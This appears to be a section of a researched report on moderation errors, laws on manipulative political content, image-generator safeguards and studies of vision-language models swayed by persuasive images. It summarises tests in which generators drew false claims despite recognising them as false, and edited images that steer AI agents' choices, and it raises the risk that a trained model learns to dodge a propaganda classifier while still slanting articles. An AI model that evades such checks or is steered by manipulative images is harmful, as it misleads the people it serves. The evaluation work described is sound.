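Platforms need to correct moderation errors quickly as well as avoid them. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. The error concerned unusual account activity, not the meaning of an image, but it shows why an appeal that succeeds the next day may come too late. In Brazil, after automated restrictions affected President Lula's campaign, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

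### Whose posts get flagged by mistake

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless posts are in a minority dialect, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of these but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is only 1.45%, or 145 posts. But 50 of those posts, about a third, are in the dialect, which accounts for only 5% of all the posts.

Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from annotators who didn't recognise the dialect. When the researchers told them about it, they labelled fewer of the tweets offensive. The evidence of bias in image moderation is weaker, because the study that found over-flagging of Ukrainian jokes had almost no harmless American memes for comparison.

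People who criticise hate or violence are also particularly at risk of having their posts removed, because they often have to show what they are criticising. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which one of the charity's fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" and rejected the appeal. Protesters face a similar problem. In a statement about Meta's handling of elections, the Oversight Board (2026) cited earlier cases about an Iranian protest slogan and elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, and said automated tools must take language, nuance and political context into account.

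Human moderators make these mistakes too. In the two-buttons case, two of Facebook's moderators disagreed about which rule the meme broke, and the Board decided that it broke neither. People misclassified about 15% of the memes in the Hateful Memes test set. Reviewers work quickly, and many know little about the places the posts come from. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, so without a model, some users' posts may have no competent reviewer.

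This is a good reason to use models, but not to assume that they treat groups fairly. Different moderators make different mistakes, so a second reviewer may catch the first one's error. A model tends to repeat the same mistake on every copy of a meme, and running it again may not help. A useful comparison would test models and moderators on the same posts under the same policy, and report errors separately for each language, for satire and for political speech.

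Platforms haven't published enough to make that comparison. In a 2026 decision, the Oversight Board again urged Meta to compare its accuracy across languages and regions. In October, the Board complained that Meta often cites how many accounts it has removed but has no public measures of how well its election enforcement works.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation, but the ban is narrow. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three further conditions hold:

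1. The system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban does not cover memes made by hand, however manipulative they are. Most AI-made attack ads would probably escape it too, because a single ad changes so few votes that a regulator would struggle to prove the second condition.

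The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, relies on disclosure. A political ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor, and the publisher must say whether it targeted the ad at particular groups. The definition covers ads by or for politicians and parties, and other messages "liable and designed to influence" a vote. This is close to a legal test of persuasive intent, but it depends on the sponsor, context and audience as well as the content. The definition excludes unpaid personal opinions, so it doesn't cover most memes. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply, so they must now recognise such ads to reject them.

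The Digital Services Act is the main European law for ordinary posts. It doesn't require platforms to remove lawful content just because it is manipulative, and it forbids governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. When a platform removes a post, it must give the user a reason and disclose whether it used automation. It can't decide the user's complaint by automated means alone. Platforms must also report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates, and the largest must break these down by EU language. If the largest platforms published this breakdown for memes specifically, it would supply much of the missing evidence on unequal errors.

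In 2026, according to Wallace, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally or pay a daily fine of 500,000 reais. Prosecutors later said that Meta hadn't properly explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors.

American law on speech mainly restricts the government. The First Amendment protects political persuasion, most satire and many false statements. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell couldn't collect damages for distress caused by a crude parody ad in *Hustler* magazine, because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. Private platforms can set stricter rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that choosing which posts to show in a feed can be protected expression. Section 230, a federal law, also shields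 platforms from most lawsuits over what they host or remove.

State laws that require platforms to police political deepfakes can conflict with both Section 230 and the First Amendment. California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024, and a federal judge struck both down in August 2025. The judge ruled that one, which required large platforms to block or label such content, conflicted with Section 230, and that the other violated the First Amendment. The challengers included the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris.

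False voting instructions are easier to prohibit, but they can still be hard to prosecute. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images that looked like Clinton campaign ads and told her supporters to vote by text message, which is impossible. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined an agreement with others. The court held that posting the memes was not enough, even if Mackey meant to stop people from voting.

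## Models as makers and targets of persuasive images

Platforms see an image only after somebody has made it. The developer of an image generator can step in earlier and can read the user's request, which moderators don't have. If a user asks for a picture that will "make people suspicious of the newcomers without saying so", the intent is explicit in the request. A model that interprets images poorly can therefore still catch some misuse of its own image tools, but only when users state their intent this openly.

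### Three places to check

An image system can check the request before it draws anything and check the draft before the user sees it. If the company that runs the system also runs the site where the image appears, it can check the finished post too.

The ferry meme could pass all three checks. Its maker might ask an image generator for "families with suitcases walking off a ferry in the evening", and both the request and the draft would be harmless. He could then add "Reminder: lock your doors tonight" in a phone app and post the result in a town group. The platform would see the finished meme but not the request, and the generator's developer would never see the caption. If he instead asked for the caption as part of the picture, the draft would contain the whole meme, but the checker would still have no information about the town's quarrel over newcomers.

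Stricter checking would also block legitimate work, because many customers want persuasive images, such as road-safety posters. Park and Kim found that VLMs tend to over-predict persuasiveness, so a rule against persuasive drafts would also block many images that aren't persuasive.

### What developers forbid

Developers' rules cover more than their checks do. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids using the company's services "to manipulate or deceive people" or for political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says the campaigning ban covers "scaled campaign messaging", including visual assets, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It adds that advocacy "may be direct or implied", so an image can break the rule even if it has no slogan.

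The word "scaled" makes this rule hard to enforce one image at a time. A flattering portrait of a candidate might be for a school project, but 500 variations from one account look like a campaign, so the company would have to examine the account's history as well as each request. The ferry meme mentions no candidate, party or ballot measure, so only the broader ban on manipulation would seem to cover it.

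Midjourney's rules, as ConductAtlas quotes them, forbid images for political campaigns or to influence an election, without mentioning scale. Google's general AI policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when the user makes them "in order to deceive". The request to the generator often doesn't reveal whether the user intends to deceive, because a teacher who wants an example of a hoax may send the same request as a hoaxer.

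OpenAI publishes system cards that describe its models' risks and safeguards. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 warns that the model's heightened realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political ones. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the newer version builds on the same foundations, with added safeguards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for version 2.6. Safeguards against deepfakes wouldn't necessarily help with the ferry picture, which doesn't imitate a real person.

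In 2025, OpenAI downgraded persuasion in the framework it uses to assess dangerous capabilities, and chose to handle misuse through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That is a fair point, but a company can enforce its terms only if it notices violations, so relying on them makes detection more important.

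Watermarks solve a narrower problem, since they show only that AI made an image. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that images from ChatGPT would carry SynthID, an invisible mark that software can read. Models seem to need such marks to recognise AI-made material. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on videos from OpenAI's generator, Sora. When the videos had no watermarks, the chatbots failed to identify 78% to 95% of them as AI-made.

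### Tests of the safeguards

Outside tests suggest that image generators often produce what their developers' rules forbid. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro on 30 false claims then circulating online. The generator produced a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt. In three cases it added unrequested credible details, such as a real news presenter. The visible watermark was easy to crop out, although the images also carried SynthID, an invisible watermark.

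In DeceptionDecoded, the dataset of simulated news deception, Wu and colleagues likewise found that image generators nearly always produced the requested misleading pictures.

Developers respond to some failures. In July 2026, Google added its Nano Banana 2 image generator to Google Earth, and within a day people were using it to make false images of real places. Google withdrew the feature and promised stricter safeguards, according to the OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026).

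In the largest of these tests, *False Claims, Credible Images* (October 2026), Ye, Li and colleagues requested images of 1,000 false claims, each in ten formats, including newspaper pages, official documents and phone alerts. They also asked the models directly whether the claims were false. An image counted as a success only if GPT-5.4 gave it full marks for conveying the claim accurately and completely. The last three columns show how often different checks stopped an attempt.

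| Generator | Recognised the claim as false | Drew it in full | Stopped by a request check | Stopped by an image check | Stopped by a truth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 76.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 93.0% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 35.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 68.4% |

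GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked, but still drew most of them. The relevant knowledge was therefore available to the models, but they didn't apply it when drawing.

GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and GPT-4o checked the resulting images, but neither check stopped more than a third of attempts. Requiring the generator to assess whether a claim was true before drawing it worked much better for most models.

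The exact percentages in the last three columns are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues count an attempt as stopped whenever it doesn't produce a fully successful image. By that definition, 23% of the direct requests to GPT-Image-2 were stopped with no added check, a higher share than the request check reportedly stopped. The percentages in those columns must come from different requests or a different way of counting, so they are better for comparing the checks than for predicting how many images each would prevent.

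The test also provides little evidence about implied messages. Three of the generators did much worse with documentary photographs, depicting the full claim only 18% to 24% of the time. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger safeguards for photographs. But the images in this format still averaged about 4 out of 5 for conveying the claim, so the rates may instead have been low because a photograph without words can rarely state a whole claim. The scoring counts a picture that only hints at a falsehood as a failure, even if viewers understand the hint.

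A truth check would miss the ferry meme too, since it contains no stated claim. The benchmark also left out fictional scenarios, so its results don't measure how often a truth check would block satire.

### Evidence from text

Studies of AI-written text suggest that models miss subtle persuasion more often than overt persuasion. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models rewrite persuasive texts by people, then had the same models judge, zero-shot, whether texts were persuasive. The table compares the average F1 on English texts with the score on the human originals.

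| How the models wrote the text | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased the original | 0.67% lower |
| Made the persuasion stronger | 5.33% higher |
| Wrote freely from a one-sentence summary | 9.75% higher |
| Made the persuasion subtler | 20.42% lower |

AI-written persuasion was not harder to detect in general. Text that the models wrote freely was easier to detect, perhaps because the persuasion was overdone. Subtle texts were consistently harder to detect across datasets and detectors, and the pattern also held in five other languages. Some of the subtle texts may have been less persuasive. Human checkers judged nearly all of a sample of the AI-written texts to be persuasive and consistent with the instructions, but they didn't measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind.

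Training can greatly reduce overt propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles. A trained classifier labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles, 99% of Mistral Small 3's and 77% of Llama 3.1's as propaganda. Telling GPT-4o in its system instructions not to produce propaganda made no real difference.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same thesis, one propagandistic and one not. The most effective method, ORPO, raises the probability of the non-propagandistic article and lowers that of the other in a single training process. It cut the share of propaganda from 77% to 10%, and the average number of propaganda techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8. Two people who checked 50 of the new articles without knowing their source agreed almost entirely with the classifier.

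Together, the two studies point to a risk that a model trained this way could learn to avoid the devices the technique classifier looks for, such as loaded language and name calling, while still slanting an article by what it leaves out. Jose and colleagues didn't test whether readers found the new articles less persuasive. An image generator trained to avoid flags, weapons and angry crowds might still make persuasive images like the ferry picture, which contains none of them.

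### Using images to persuade a model

Models also look at images on people's behalf, for example when an AI agent chooses a hotel from its photographs. *MMPersuade* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how far persuasive images influence six VLMs. Its 450 conversations are divided equally among sales, personal choices and behaviour such as health, and false claims. In one sales conversation, the model plays Tom, who likes Starbucks, while Jerry tries to win him over to a local café, The Bean Palace.

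Each conversation has three versions, in which Jerry sends only text, text with a written description of an image, or text with the image itself. The image might show bored customers queuing at a chain next to a smiling barista at the café.

The score rewards persuasion that is both early and strong. In its simpler form it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{P}{T},$$

where $T$ is the turn at which the model first gives in and $P$ is the strength of its agreement at that point, from 0 to 1. If Tom comes round at the second turn with an agreement of 4 out of 5, the score is $0.8/2 = 0.40$. If he never does, it is 0. For false claims, $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the false answer.

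| Model | Sales: text | Sales: description | Sales: image | False claims: text | False claims: description | False claims: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.205 | 0.318 | 0.436 | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.073 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.073 | 0.150 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
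| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.208 | 0.241 | 0.304 | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.243 | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.273 |

Images raised every model's score. In the sales conversations, describing the image without showing it produced between a third and two-thirds of the increase, so some of the effect comes from what the image depicts rather than from seeing it. The researchers also rewrote the text to refer to the image, which may have strengthened the argument.

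The most effective strategy in sales was usually reciprocity, offering a favour so that the other person wants to return it. With false claims, adding images made appeals to credibility more effective (from 0.078 with text alone to 0.125 with images), as well as appeals to logic (from 0.083 to 0.116), but hardly changed the effect of emotional appeals (from 0.076 to 0.078). The models seem to have responded most to images that looked like evidence. Image generators are good at producing such images, as the fake newspapers and documents in Ye and colleagues' test show.

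It is less clear that the models changed their own judgement. A model playing Tom may be writing a plausible scene in which a friend changes Tom's mind. In another test, Qiu and colleagues told models to act as an assistant that sticks strictly to the user's stated preference. The image's advantage over text fell from 0.148 to −0.014 for GPT-4o and from 0.091 to 0.002 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 0.135 to 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The role explains most of the effect for two of the three models, so developers can reduce it by giving an agent clear instructions.

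### Edited pictures and choices

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, tested how nine VLMs chose between pairs of products, houses, hotels or job candidates from pictures. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the experiment didn't depend on their playing a persuadable character. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever image comes first.

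The researchers edited the pictures with an image generator, which had to make the item more appealing without changing the item itself, and improved the edits over repeated rounds. In their own method, Gemini 3 Flash chose between two versions and gave its reasons, and a language model used those reasons to write new editing instructions for the rejected version.

A single edit raised an image's chance of selection by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and further rounds of editing often added another 10 to 30 points. Most of the successful edits were familiar from advertising: warm light and plants for hotels, twilight and tidy gardens for houses, business clothes for job candidates, and scenes of everyday use for products.

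People responded in much the same way as the models. In an experiment with 154 participants, original pictures won about 29% of their comparisons, pictures with one edit 59%, and pictures from the researchers' own method 66%. However, an agent that makes thousands of bookings could repeat the mistake of favouring an edited picture far more often than one traveller could.

Some of these choices are also reasonable, since a hotel room with better furniture is a better room if the furniture is really there. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their edits could add minor amenities as well as change the presentation. Warm light is a cleaner test of persuasion than a new armchair because it gives a guest much less reason to prefer the room.

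They also tried a defence in which an image model evens out irrelevant differences, such as lighting, before the VLM compares the pictures. Three passes reduced the advantage of the edited pictures but didn't remove it, and the models' choices depended more often on the order of the images.

### Whether images make models share news

*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, tested four small or older models on 250 true and 250 false political news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models rated how likely a social media user would be to reshare each item, with and without its picture. The table shows how much the picture increased resharing, relative to the rate without it.

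| Model | False news | True news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| All four | 14.5% | 5.3% |

The absolute increase in resharing was also larger for false news, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Only Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant absolute difference. The absolute comparison matters because the models shared false news less often to begin with, so relative increases can exaggerate the difference. Pairing the text with a blank image had no significant effect on resharing, so the content of the pictures seems to matter.

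The main weakness is that Plebe and colleagues asked the models what a described user would do, because the models often refused to say what they would do themselves. People find claims with pictures more credible, so a model that predicts a user will share more of them may be right. The users' described personalities also changed the answers, and a psychopathic profile increased predicted resharing for all four models. The researchers note that they had no human data on how often each kind of user shares. Their results would matter most for a system that chooses posts by imitating its users.

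### Being moved and noticing

A model that is swayed by an image may still be able to detect the persuasion in it, as people sometimes do. A shopper can know why a bakery blows the smell of bread into the street and still go in. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, people warned about a deepfake mostly believed the warning, but the video still swayed them.

Models that are similarly good at detecting manipulation can also differ in how easily they are persuaded. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each detected about half of the subtle image distortions in DeceptionDecoded. When shown images in sales conversations, GPT-4o had a persuasion score of 0.453 and Gemini had 0.155. With false claims, GPT-4o had the lower score, 0.136 compared with Gemini's 0.193. Results from two models and two different sets of images can't establish how detection and susceptibility are related, but they don't support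 using one to measure the other.

A model can also be unaffected by an image because it failed to detect the message. If it identifies only a ferry and some advice about doors, the meme won't shift its answers against the newcomers. And a model that changes its advice after seeing a road-safety poster may have detected the persuasive intent and judged the reason to be good.

To measure both abilities, researchers could give one model several hundred matched pairs of images. Both images in a pair would contain the same facts relevant to a decision, but only one would add an implied message. For the ferry photograph, the caption with the implied message could be "Reminder: lock your doors tonight", and the neutral one could be "The 6:15 is running late". The model would recommend how many extra police officers, from 0 to 10, the town should send to the harbour.

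The researchers would run four kinds of separate conversation:

1. The model gives its advice straight away. The difference between the two captions measures how far the message moves it.
2. The model says whether the image implies anything it doesn't state, and if so what. The neutral images show how often it raises false alarms.
3. The model answers that question first and then gives its advice.
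4. The model counts the suitcases first and then gives its advice, in case any close look at the image changes the answer.

If the model detects the smear but still sends more police in the first and third conversations, detecting it doesn't protect the model. If the effect disappears only in the third, a developer could reduce it by having the model look for implied messages before it decides. If the model neither detects the smear nor changes its advice, it may lose its resistance once it learns to understand memes. The test should also include images that show a good reason to send help, such as smoke coming from the ferry, so that a model can't pass by ignoring every image.
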